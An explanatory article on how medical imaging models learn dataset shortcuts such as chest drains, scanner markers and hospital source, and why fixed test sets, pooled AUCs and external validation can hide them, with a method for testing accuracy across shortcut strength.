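# Testing diagnostic imaging models for dataset shortcuts, and what certification checks

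## What is a dataset shortcut in medical imaging?

A diagnostic imaging model is a computer program that uses a medical image, such as an X-ray or a CT scan, to estimate whether a patient has a particular disease. Developers build nearly all current models by machine learning, which fits the program to thousands of images that already carry a diagnosis, rather than by writing the signs of the disease into it. A dataset shortcut is a feature the model relies on that predicts the diagnosis in those images but is not a sign of the disease. For example, a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray can become a shortcut if that hospital supplied most of the images of sick patients. A model that relies on the stamp can do very well on images from the same source but fail on patients for whom the stamp no longer predicts the disease.

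### From image to diagnosis

Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, explains that labelled images are usually divided into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to compare versions of it during development, and a test set for the final measurement. For each training image, the model computes a score between 0 and 1. The training procedure compares that score with the label, 1 for diseased and 0 for healthy, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole training set, often for dozens of rounds.

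Diagnostic imaging models are trained only on images and their labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, traces the shortcut problem to this limitation. A label marks an image as diseased without specifying which features show the disease, so a model that uses an irrelevant feature can do as well on the training objective as one that uses the right feature. Training tends to favour the irrelevant feature when it is simpler or less noisy than the signs of the disease.

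To turn a score such as 0.62 into a diagnosis, someone has to set a decision threshold, say 0.5, and the software then reports disease for every score at or above it. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so researchers often quote the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one: 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing, and less than 0.5 for a model that tends to score healthy cases higher. Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022) point out in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* that the AUC does not depend on the proportion of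 diseased people in the sample. It does depend on which diseased and healthy people the sample contains, and this can matter a great deal for a model with a shortcut.

### The chest drain

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is clearly visible on an X-ray. Hospital archives therefore hold many X-rays of pneumothorax patients taken after treatment had begun.

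*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on NIH-CXR14, an archive of 112,120 chest X-rays released by the US National Institutes of Health. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, labelled the test images for chest drains and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. For the dataset's official test split, *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,692 drains among 2,665 pneumothorax images, or 63%.

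The lower figure is what matters in the clinic, because a detector is most useful for patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet, and those patients have no drain. It adds little for patients with a drain, who have already been diagnosed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe untreated pneumothoraces as life-threatening and treated ones as usually benign. Gooßen, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Pneumothorax Detection and Localization in Chest Radiographs*, also call early detection crucial. An overall score based largely on treated patients overstates how well the model finds the undiagnosed cases that a hospital would buy it to detect.

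The drain here is a cue, meaning an image feature that might serve as a shortcut, whether or not a given model uses it. It becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it. Drain and diagnosis combine in four ways. In an aligned case the cue points to the correct label, and in a conflicting case it points to the wrong one:

| | Drain visible | No drain visible |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | aligned (treated) | conflicting (untreated) |
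| No pneumothorax | conflicting | aligned |

Shortcut strength, written ρ, is the share of cases in a dataset that are aligned. If half the patients have a pneumothorax and half have a drain, ρ = 0.5 means the drain carries no information about the diagnosis, and ρ = 1 means it predicts the diagnosis perfectly. A confounder is a factor associated with both the image's appearance and the diagnosis. Suppose a dataset comes from two hospitals, and only one has a chest surgery unit. That hospital's patients have more pneumothoraces, and its X-ray machine produces images with distinctive contrast and noise. The hospital is then a confounder, and the machine's noise is another cue.

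A simple example shows why training picks up such a cue. Suppose half the patients have a pneumothorax, and a drain appears in 75% of them and in 25% of the others, so that ρ = 0.75. The odds of pneumothorax are then 3 to 1 among patients with a drain and 1 to 3 among those without. If drains and the look of the lung are unrelated within each diagnosis, a model whose scores match the frequencies in its training data will give two X-rays with identical lungs odds that differ ninefold when only one shows a drain. This inference is sound on the training data. Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that ordinary training works this way, fitting the scores of each group, with and without a drain, to that group's own rate of disease.

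Kina and Petersen also measured the effect by training a model in the standard way on X-rays from the public CheXpert collection, with a drain in 75% of the pneumothorax cases and 25% of the others. The model reached an AUC of 0.995 on cases where the drain and pneumothorax were both present or both absent, but 0.226 on cases where only one was present. In the latter cases, a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax scored higher than an untreated pneumothorax patient about 77% of the time. The test set held only 100 images, and the drain labels came from another neural network of middling accuracy, but ten training runs gave nearly the same result. When Kina and Petersen used the known drain status of each image to adjust the scores of patients with and without drains to a common disease rate, the AUC was 0.73 on both kinds of cases. The model had therefore extracted usable information about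 the lungs, but the drain had outweighed it in the original scores.

### Failures that resemble a shortcut

Every classifier makes mistakes because some images are blurred, some labels are wrong and some disease is faint. These random errors affect patients with and without a chest drain alike. When a model relies on a shortcut such as the drain, it misses disease mostly in patients who lack that cue and raises false alarms mostly in healthy patients who have it.

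Accuracy also falls at new hospitals for reasons that involve no shortcut. Kooi, who works at the imaging-AI company Lunit, gives the example of a model with a sensitivity of 100% on one manufacturer's scanners and 50% on another's. At a hospital where 90% of the images come from the first manufacturer, overall sensitivity is 95%. At a hospital with the reverse proportions, the same model has an overall sensitivity of 55%.

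Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, separated the performance a model loses when a shortcut, here a chest drain, is absent from the performance it loses on another dataset. They trained on up to 24,000 CheXpert images and tested on selections in which the healthy patients never had a drain. On CheXpert, the AUC was 0.85 when every pneumothorax patient had a drain and 0.77 when none did. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found a gap in the same direction, but about twice as wide. On NIH-CXR14, the AUC was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without. The fall from 0.77 to 0.66 must come from other differences between the datasets, since none of the images behind those two figures contained a drain. Some of those differences could be shortcuts that nobody has labelled.

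Unequal performance between groups of patients is just as easy to misread. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity was 0.981 over all fractures and 0.900 over the 38 subtle ones. The difficulty of seeing a faint fracture line is enough to explain the gap. Training can also put small lesions at a disadvantage. Kooi reports a breast-scan model that did worse on small tumours because they contributed less to each parameter update.

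The same doubt applies to the drain, because pneumothoraces without one may be smaller on average and so harder to detect, which could explain part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77. But difficulty alone can only lower an AUC towards 0.5, the level of guessing. Kina and Petersen measured 0.226 on conflicting cases, so something other than difficulty must be reversing the ranking.

### Where cues come from

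*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates cues that exist in the world from cues that data collection creates. Chest drains accompany pneumothorax in any hospital that treats it, so a larger or more careful sample would not remove the association. Data collection creates a cue when, for example, researchers pool images and most diseased cases come from one hospital while most healthy cases come from another. Any difference between the two hospitals' images then predicts the label, including scanner noise and the typeface of the annotations.

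A dataset can contain shortcuts even if all its images come from one hospital. PadChest, collected at a hospital in Alicante, contains images from two makes of X-ray machine. In the training portion that Pedersen and colleagues used, each make accounts for about half the images, but 219 of the 248 pneumothorax cases come from the Philips machine. Pneumothorax is therefore more than seven times as common in the Philips images as in the others. The other machine's images also carry a letter "R" in the corner, so a text marker and a pattern of scanner noise are both correlated with the diagnosis, and it is hard to tell which of them a model uses.

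How a hospital routes its patients also affects its images. Staff X-ray very ill patients lying in bed, using a portable machine, while patients who can walk are X-rayed standing up in the radiology department. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* lists this difference in position, text fonts and chest drains among the cues that misled models built during the COVID-19 pandemic. In orthopaedics, the review *Who Is the Surgeon Now* describes hip-fracture models that relied on characteristics of the patient and the care process, and whose performance collapsed once those factors were balanced.

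Medical devices are similar cues, since their presence reflects a doctor's earlier suspicion. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that a general-purpose image-and-text model, when asked to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, relied heavily on a feature that responded to pacemaker wires and ECG leads. Some cues are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks identified patients' race from scans where experts could not see it.

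### Beer, beans and knees

A 2024 study of knee X-rays by Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling showed how much an image holds besides disease. The team used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research collection. They trained ResNet18, a small standard network, to predict whether patients abstained from beer and whether they abstained from refried beans, neither of which is visible in a knee. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Both scores are weak for a diagnostic test but well above the 0.5 expected if the images held nothing relevant.

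The researchers attribute the result to patterns such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site. An earlier paper from the same group, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), makes that plausible. They used the same collection and network to identify the clinical centre that had taken an X-ray, with over 95% accuracy. The models could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. Patients and their outcomes differed markedly between centres. If eating and drinking habits differ too, recognising the centre would help a network predict beer drinking.

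Attempts to remove the offending information had little success. Hill says in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that preventing the model from learning one element leads it to learn another that it had previously ignored. He and Schilling conclude that claims to have discovered new patterns in medical images by this method need much stronger proof than predictive accuracy. They also caution, in a passage quoted by Health Imaging, that showing a network can learn to spot such variables "merely establishes potential" and does not mean that it does so when trained for some other task.

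### A cue in the data is not yet a shortcut

A model may also be able to detect a chest drain without relying on it to diagnose pneumothorax. Drains are easy to detect. After 30 minutes of training on one graphics card, the network in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. Yet *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020), a developer's account of its own product, reports a pneumothorax detector that performed comparably on images with and without drains. This may be because the system first outlines the lungs and then classifies the patches most likely to show a pneumothorax.

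Newer models that learn from paired images and reports may still rely on shortcuts. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, and five detected pneumothorax better in images with chest drains than in images without. The sixth is not an example of robustness, because it could hardly detect pneumothorax on another dataset, where its AUC was 0.45. Sourget and colleagues also recovered patients' age and sex from the models' internal representations, but they warn that this does not establish that the models use either one for diagnosis.

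A small performance gap between groups can hide a shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of MedCLIP, one of those six models, and measured an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. Each group includes both diseased and healthy patients, all with the same drain status, so the drain cannot help separate them within a group. A classifier that relied heavily on drains could therefore still produce two similar AUCs. The drain labels are also questionable. A network generated the labels for patients without pneumothorax, and when Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of the images themselves, three labelled "no drain" had a drain in them.

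## Why does passing a fixed test set not show that a shortcut is absent?

Developers usually support claims about a diagnostic model with its score on a fixed test set, a set of labelled cases that they kept out of training and whose composition does not change. A model can score highly on such a set while relying heavily on a shortcut. Because the numbers of aligned and conflicting cases never change, the set has a single shortcut strength for any one cue. If that strength is high, a model that reads only the cue can get as many cases right as a model that reads the disease, and their accuracy then doesn't show which model uses the shortcut.

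### A worked example with 1,000 X-rays

Suppose a test set has 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a pneumothorax, and 95% of the cases are aligned (ρ = 0.95). Then 475 of the pneumothorax patients have a chest drain, and 475 of the other patients have none. In the remaining 50 cases, which conflict, 25 patients have a pneumothorax but no drain, and 25 have a drain but no pneumothorax.

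A model that reports pneumothorax whenever it detects a drain, and never otherwise, is right in all 950 aligned cases and wrong in all 50 conflicting ones, so it scores 95%. A second model that ignores drains and classifies from the lung itself gets the same score if it is correct in 95% of cases of either kind. Sensitivity and specificity do not separate the two models either. Both are 95% for the first model, and also for the second if its error rate is the same in sick and healthy patients.

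A model that uses both the lung and the drain can score higher than a model that uses only one of them. If it correctly classifies all 950 cases where the drain matches the diagnosis and 20 of the 50 where it doesn't, it scores 97% but still gets most of the mismatched cases wrong.

| Model | Correct among 950 aligned cases | Correct among 50 conflicting cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
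| Reads only the drain | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Reads only the disease | about 902 | about 48 | 95% |
| Reads both | 950 | 20 | 97% |

In an emergency department where no patient has a chest drain yet, a model that relies on seeing drains would miss every pneumothorax, while a model that detects the disease itself would still find about 95% of them.

Accuracy above ρ, the share of aligned cases, rules out complete reliance on a known cue, because the aligned cases cannot supply all of the correct answers. A model with accuracy A > ρ must be right in at least (A − ρ)/(1 − ρ) of the conflicting cases. On this test set, a model with 99% accuracy must have got at least 40 of the 50 conflicting cases right, while a model with 95% accuracy may have got none of them right. But a tester can calculate this minimum only if someone has labelled the cue in the test images, because ρ is otherwise unknown.

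Once those labels exist, it is better to report the 50 conflicting cases separately. The drain-reader gets none of them right and the disease-reader about 48, a difference the overall score does not show. Fifty cases are enough to tell these two extremes apart, but too few to put a tight limit on a model's error rate. A test set with a different ρ would also separate the models, since the drain-reader's accuracy always equals ρ.

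### Underspecification

The equal test scores of the model that detects drains and the model that detects disease are an instance of a general problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions and no basis for preferring one. If the procedure chooses only by performance on the held-out data, its choice among models that perform equally well is arbitrary.

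Which image features a network learns to use may depend on something as trivial as the random seed, the number that determines its starting values. D'Amour and colleagues changed only such details in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. The resulting models performed the same on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which check behaviour the ordinary test does not cover. Some models that differed only in their seed had learned different shortcuts. A developer who retrains a product on the same data and gets the same score therefore cannot assume that the new version uses the same image features as the old one.

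An independent test set can be used to predict average performance on future cases from the same distribution. A model that relies on chest drains to identify pneumothorax will be right about 95% of the time, as long as future patients have the same mixture of drains and pneumothoraces. Its score is not evidence of how it will perform on patients with a different mixture.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate model for the training distribution has to use the cue. Their example is a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink improves the prediction because a doctor may know things about the patient that the photograph does not show. In the X-ray example, the 95% tie is underspecification, whereas the 97% model scores higher because of a structural conflict. When models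 tie, a developer may get one that ignores the drain by training again, but if the drain improves the score, every run that optimises the score is pushed towards using it.

### What the overall pneumothorax score concealed

The chest-drain study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues was an early demonstration of this problem in real data. Their model reproduced a well-known published system, and its overall AUC closely matched the published figure, so it had passed by the usual standard. A radiologist then reviewed the cases the model had missed and noticed that many lacked a drain. The team could not score patients with and without drains separately until he had labelled the drains. The positive predictive value, the share of the model's alarms that are correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without.

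If both comparisons use the same healthy patients, the overall AUC is the average of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without, weighted by the number of pneumothorax patients in each group. Pedersen and colleagues count drains in 63% of those patients' images, which gives an average of 0.88. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put the share at 80%, which would give 0.91, so the 63% figure fits the reported overall AUC of 0.87 better. The same model would score 0.93 on a test set with drains in 95% of the pneumothorax cases and 0.77 on one with no drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warned that a model like this could win regulatory approval on its overall result and then harm patients.

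The mix of drains can also create a misleading performance gap between groups of patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a statistically significant gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection on CheXpert with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced drains between the sexes (p > 0.1). Much of the apparent gap was therefore due to the drains. Newer systems that combine images with text need the same scrutiny. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models whose average accuracy hides a sharp drop in performance on particular findings.

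### How pooling raised a mammography score

Combining test data from several hospitals can even raise the score of a model that has a shortcut. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a network on breast X-rays from Washington University in St. Louis and a UK National Health Service collection. On screening exams, its AUC was 0.838 for the US data and 0.892 for the UK data, but 0.945 for the two combined, which is higher than any average of the separate figures could be.

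The pooled AUC also compares cancers from one country with cancer-free exams from the other, so it is not such an average. Cancer was present in 31.4% of the UK test exams, which were deliberately enriched with cancers, but in only 0.9% of the US ones. The UK contributed 590 of the 692 cancers in the pooled set, and the US contributed 11,491 of the 12,781 cancer-free exams. In about 77% of all possible pairs, the cancer comes from the UK and the cancer-free exam from the US. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising which country each image came from.

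Recognising the country was easy. A network that Tsue and colleagues trained for that task had an AUC of 0.954, and their cancer model gave UK exams higher scores on average whether or not cancer was present. They report that the model's AUC was 0.367 higher for UK cancers against US cancer-free exams than for the reverse combination. Together with the exam counts and the published AUCs, this puts the two cross-country figures at roughly 0.98 and 0.61:

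| Exam with cancer | Exam without cancer | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | US | 77% | about 0.98 |
| US | US | 13% | 0.838 |
| UK | UK | 9% | 0.892 |
| US | UK | 1% | about 0.61 |

The top row contains the aligned pairs and the bottom row contains the conflicting ones. Conflicting pairs are so rare that the poor result on them hardly affects the total.

Tsue and colleagues then retrained the network, sampling the two countries equally for both cancers and cancer-free exams. The AUC rose to 0.861 in the US and 0.918 in the UK, while the pooled AUC fell to 0.920. When they next left out diagnostic exams, which contained a far higher share of cancers than screening exams, the AUC was 0.882 in the US, 0.919 in the UK and 0.905 for the pool. Ranking the three models by pooled AUC therefore reverses their ranking by US or UK AUC. The US ranking is uncertain, because the US test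 set contained only 102 cancers and the confidence intervals overlap. The company Whiterabbit AI funded the study, which tested the models only on data from the two sources that had supplied the training images.

A model can still rely on a shortcut when its pooled AUC is no higher than its best AUC on a single source. The last of the three models had an AUC of 0.925 on US exams from an older scanner, 0.860 on those from a newer one and 0.882 on both together, so pooling had not inflated the result. But cancers were more common on the newer scanner, and the model tended to give images from that scanner higher scores. Tsue and colleagues recommend separate results for each source, and suggest that trials that rely on a combined AUC consider balancing the proportion of cancers across sites.

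### Subgroups in cancer pathology

In the mammography study, the cue came from data collection. In cancer pathology, cues can also come from the tumour itself. Researchers train models on microscope images of tissue to predict biomarkers, which are molecular features, such as gene mutations, that guide treatment. They hope to avoid the cost and delay of a molecular test.

The University of Warwick's release *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (March 2026) describes a study of such models by Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues. They analysed samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers from 8,221 patients, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). Many biomarkers occur together. In colorectal cancer, for instance, mutations in the BRAF gene often accompany microsatellite instability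 (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A model that recognises the effects of MSI can therefore predict BRAF mutations well in any test set where the two usually coincide.

The researchers can check whether a model depends on MSI by testing it only on MSI-positive tumours, where MSI status cannot help it identify BRAF mutations. Warwick reports that accuracy fell substantially within such subgroups and within high-grade breast cancers, whose cells look especially abnormal. A high overall AUC is then of little use to a doctor. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the researchers' explanation that a model that confuses MSI with a BRAF mutation would misguide the choice of treatment.

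Performance can also fall within a subgroup because the remaining cases are harder to tell apart. Comparing the model with the cue alone avoids this problem. For certain biomarkers, the models reached just over 80% accuracy, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, gave about 75%. The images therefore added only about five percentage points to what the grade provided. In the X-ray example, the drain-reader's 95% is likewise the score that any other model has to beat. Tsue and colleagues made a similar comparison by training a network on mammograms from which they had removed the breast, leaving only the text markers. It still reached an AUC of 0.691 on the US images.

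Unlike a text marker, tumour grade carries real medical information. A model that relies on it may still be useful, but it has not been shown to work as a replacement for a molecular test.

### Do larger and more varied test sets solve the problem?

One possible response is to improve the test data rather than use a different kind of test. The promising remedies listed in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) include large, representative datasets and comprehensive out-of-distribution tests, which use data that differ from the training data. A common test of this kind is external validation, which uses data from hospitals that supplied no training data.

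In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in X-rays, as many groups had early in the pandemic. Their 408 COVID-19 X-rays came from a public repository of images gathered from journal articles and websites, and all the negative images came from the US National Institutes of Health, so source and diagnosis were perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). The networks performed well on held-out images from the same sources, but in external validation on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain they lost half of their predictive performance.

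DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the loss in performance. Simpler models generalised no better. Some Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs, so the team also tried counting X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, but the loss remained. Networks trained on the Spanish data did well on held-out Spanish images and poorly on the other dataset, even though both the positive and the negative Spanish images came from one region. The team audited hundreds of models because chance in training can produce different ones, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent, although several hospitals had installed at least one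 of them for unclear purposes.

There are similar cases in pathology. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, cites mutation classifiers that did worse on patients from another institution, and warns that differences in staining, scanners and patient populations can contribute to such drops.

But DeGrave and colleagues also warn that shortcuts may explain some of the performance their models kept at new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both the training and the external data, a network that recognises a patient's sex can use it to predict the disease in both. They showed that networks could identify sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and that a difference in patients' positioning occurred in both datasets. From this they conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came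 from signs of the disease. That conclusion goes somewhat further than their measurements, which do not show how much the COVID-19 models relied on sex or beam direction. The warning still holds, because an external score cannot rule out that the models used such shortcuts.

External data can expose a shortcut when the link between cue and diagnosis is weaker there than in the training data, or reversed. This will often be true of a scanner's noise pattern, since another hospital may use different scanners or assign them to patients differently. It may not be true of chest drains, because other hospitals use them too. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested their CheXpert-trained model on another archive, it still did better on patients with drains, so an external test set with many drains would have made the model look more accurate than it was.

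More data of the same kind do not help either. Suppose ten more hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays with the same ρ of 0.95. The drain-reader scores 95% on the 10,000 new images, and the margin of error shrinks from about 1.4 percentage points to 0.4, but the score still cannot distinguish the two models. The new images include 500 conflicting cases, which would be valuable if reported separately, but identifying them requires a record of the cue. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that audits by recorded patient attributes miss failures caused by properties of the image signal that appear in no clinical record.

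A model's score at another hospital may therefore fall because the scanner is unfamiliar rather than because the model uses a shortcut, and it may hold steady because both hospitals share the same cue. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes experiments in which models scored similarly on familiar data but behaved differently elsewhere, and it cautions that a model can do well even on unfamiliar data by accident. Varied test data is useful to the extent that it changes the link between the cue and the diagnosis, and to be sure that it does, a tester has to measure the link or set it deliberately.

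### Using the same test set repeatedly

The guarantee that D'Amour and colleagues describe depends on the test set being independent of the model. Developers weaken that independence each time they look at the test score, change the model and test again. The test set gradually becomes a second validation set.

When a team tests many models on the same images and picks the best, luck inflates the winning score. If a team tries 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 95%, on the same 1,000 X-rays, each score will have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points from chance alone. If the models' errors are independent, the highest score will average about 96.3%. In practice the inflation will be smaller, because models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same images. Published scores on a public test set can be inflated in the same way even if every team uses it only once, because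 teams with the best scores are more likely to publish them.

Repeated selection also favours shortcuts, even without luck. The cue predicts the label in the test set as well as in training, so versions that use it tend to score higher, and a team that keeps the highest scorer tends to keep one of them. If Tsue and colleagues had chosen among their three mammography models by pooled AUC, they would have kept the one with the lowest AUC in each country. Testing on a fresh sample from the same hospitals corrects only the inflation due to luck. On new X-rays with the same mixture of drains, the model that had scored well by luck would fall back to about 95%, while the model that uses both lung and drain would score about 97% again.

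## What happens to accuracy when the strength of a shortcut is varied?

Models with the same accuracy on a test set can differ in accuracy when the strength of its shortcut changes. Accuracy changes linearly with shortcut strength, and the slope measures how much accuracy a model loses when the shortcut points to the wrong diagnosis.

### Three meanings of strength

A tester can change how often the cue and the diagnosis agree in the test set while leaving the model unchanged, so the result describes that particular model. The test doesn't require access to the training data, so a hospital could run it on a product it has already bought.

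A researcher who controls the training can instead vary how often the cue and the diagnosis agree in the training data, and train a new model at each level. These experiments help developers by showing how strong the association has to be before a model trained with a given method learns it. They cannot show whether a finished product uses the cue, because its developer trained it on different data, and even two training runs on the same data can produce models that rely on different shortcuts.

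Strength can also mean how visible the cue is. Researchers often study this with a planted shortcut, an artificial cue they add to images so that they know whether the model uses it. Making the cue fainter or clearer in the training images again tests the training method. Changing it in the test images tests the finished model, but this requires edited images, which raise other problems.

### The accuracy line

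Let A be a model's accuracy on aligned cases and C its accuracy on conflicting cases. In a test set with shortcut strength ρ, a share ρ of the cases is aligned and the remaining 1 − ρ conflicts, so

accuracy = ρA + (1 − ρ)C = C + ρ(A − C).

Accuracy is a straight line in ρ. It runs from C, when every case conflicts, to A, when every case is aligned, so its slope is A − C. A slope of 0 means the model does equally well whichever way the cue points, and a slope of 1 means it follows the cue completely.

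On the 1,000 X-rays with ρ = 0.95, the drain-reader (A = 1, C = 0) and the disease-reader (A = C = 0.95) both scored 95%. Now take a mixed model that uses the lung and the drain, with A = 0.97 and C = 0.57. It gets about 922 of the 950 aligned cases right and about 28 of the 50 conflicting ones, so it scores 95% as well. On other mixtures the three models come apart:

| Model | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.05 |
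|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the drain | 95% | 75% | 50% | 5% |
| Reads only the disease | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Mixed | 95% | 87% | 77% | 59% |

The three models are equally accurate at ρ = 0.95, the strength of the shortcut in the original test set. At ρ = 0.5, where the drain carries no information about the disease, the mixed model's accuracy is 18 points lower than the disease-reader's.

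The slope combines two kinds of harm. If the classes and the cue are both balanced, it is the average of two differences: sensitivity with a drain minus sensitivity without one, and specificity without a drain minus specificity with one. A model with a slope of 0.4 might miss most untreated pneumothoraces or raise false alarms in most patients who have a drain for some other reason. These are different problems for a hospital, so the results should report accuracy for all four combinations of pneumothorax and drain alongside the slope.

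The AUC follows a curve rather than a straight line as ρ changes, because it compares pairs of patients. With balanced classes and a balanced cue, a share ρ² of the pairs match a diseased patient who has a drain with a healthy patient who does not. In a share (1 − ρ)², the healthy patient has the drain and the diseased patient does not. In the remaining 2ρ(1 − ρ), both patients have a drain or neither does, so the drain cannot help to rank them. The AUC is the average over all these pairs, and their shares are quadratic in ρ. Two AUCs at different strengths can still reveal a shortcut, but their difference is not the slope A − C.

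### What has to stay fixed

The formula is exact only if A and C stay the same while ρ changes. A is an average over two groups, pneumothorax patients with a drain and healthy patients without one, so it changes if their proportions change. Suppose the mixed model is right for 99% of the first group and 95% of the second. If the groups are the same size, A is 0.97. If only a tenth of the aligned cases have a pneumothorax, A falls to 0.954, although the model has not changed. A tester should therefore keep the share of diseased patients constant at every level of ρ.

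The kind of case within each group also has to stay constant. If a tester adds conflicting cases from an intensive care unit, the new X-rays differ from the old ones in much more than the drain.

*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024) provides data for a rough check of whether accuracy changes linearly with the strength of a shortcut. The researchers trained a network to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with stroke thickness as a shortcut that matched the correct group in 95% of training images (ρ = 0.95). The network's accuracy was 98.2% at ρ = 0.95, 86.4% on a balanced set (ρ = 0.5) and 79.3% at ρ = 0.05. A straight line between the first and last values gives 88.8% at ρ = 0.5, about two points above the measured accuracy. The most likely reason is a difference in case mix, since the images for the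 98.2% figure came from the training collection and the others came from a separate test collection.

### Why resampling adds no information

A tester who has only the 1,000 X-rays could build a balanced test set by drawing fewer aligned cases or by repeating the conflicting ones. Either way, the images come from the same four groups, so the tester can instead calculate the accuracy at any ρ from A and C, which is simpler than resampling and uses every image. *SpurCon* (2026), which presents a training method meant to reduce reliance on cues, uses this calculation in its evaluation. For one dataset, its training images had 95% agreement and its 2,000 test images were balanced. It reports the plain accuracy on the balanced set and a second accuracy that weights each group by its share of the training data, so one set of images gives two points on the line.

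The precision of the line depends mostly on the number of conflicting cases. With 50 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the mixed model's C of 0.57 is roughly 0.43 to 0.71. The interval for A is only about one point either side, because A is estimated from 950 cases. The estimated accuracy at ρ = 0.5 is 77%, plus or minus 7 points.

Repeating each conflicting case until there are 500 of them doesn't make the estimate more precise. A program that treats the copies as new patients would wrongly report a margin of under 3 points. Discarding 900 aligned cases to leave 50 of each kind widens the margin at ρ = 0.5 only slightly, from about 6.9 to 7.3 points. To estimate the mixed model's C to within 5 points, a tester needs about 380 conflicting cases. If 95% of the cases in an archive are aligned, finding that many requires labelling about 7,600 X-rays for whether a drain is present.

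### How to run the test

The tester must first choose a cue, and the result will apply only to that cue. Someone then labels every test image by whether the cue is present, ideally without seeing the model's output.

Because conflicting cases are rare, even a small rate of labelling errors can distort the accuracy measured on them. Suppose a drain detector is wrong in 3% of the 1,000 X-rays, regardless of diagnosis. It then puts about 28 aligned cases in the conflicting group and leaves out one or two of the 50 that belong there. More than a third of the resulting group is aligned, and the mixed model's accuracy on it appears to be 72% instead of 57%. A person should therefore check at least every image that the software puts in the conflicting group. *SpurCon* describes a way to get initial labels with less work. An expert labels a few examples with and without the cue, and the software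 gives each remaining image the label of the examples it most resembles in the network's internal representation. These labels need the same check.

All four combinations of cue and disease then need enough cases, including healthy patients with the cue. Large hospitals may have them. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, describe 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich university hospital:

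| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,082 | 394 |
| No pneumothorax | 627 | 4,155 |

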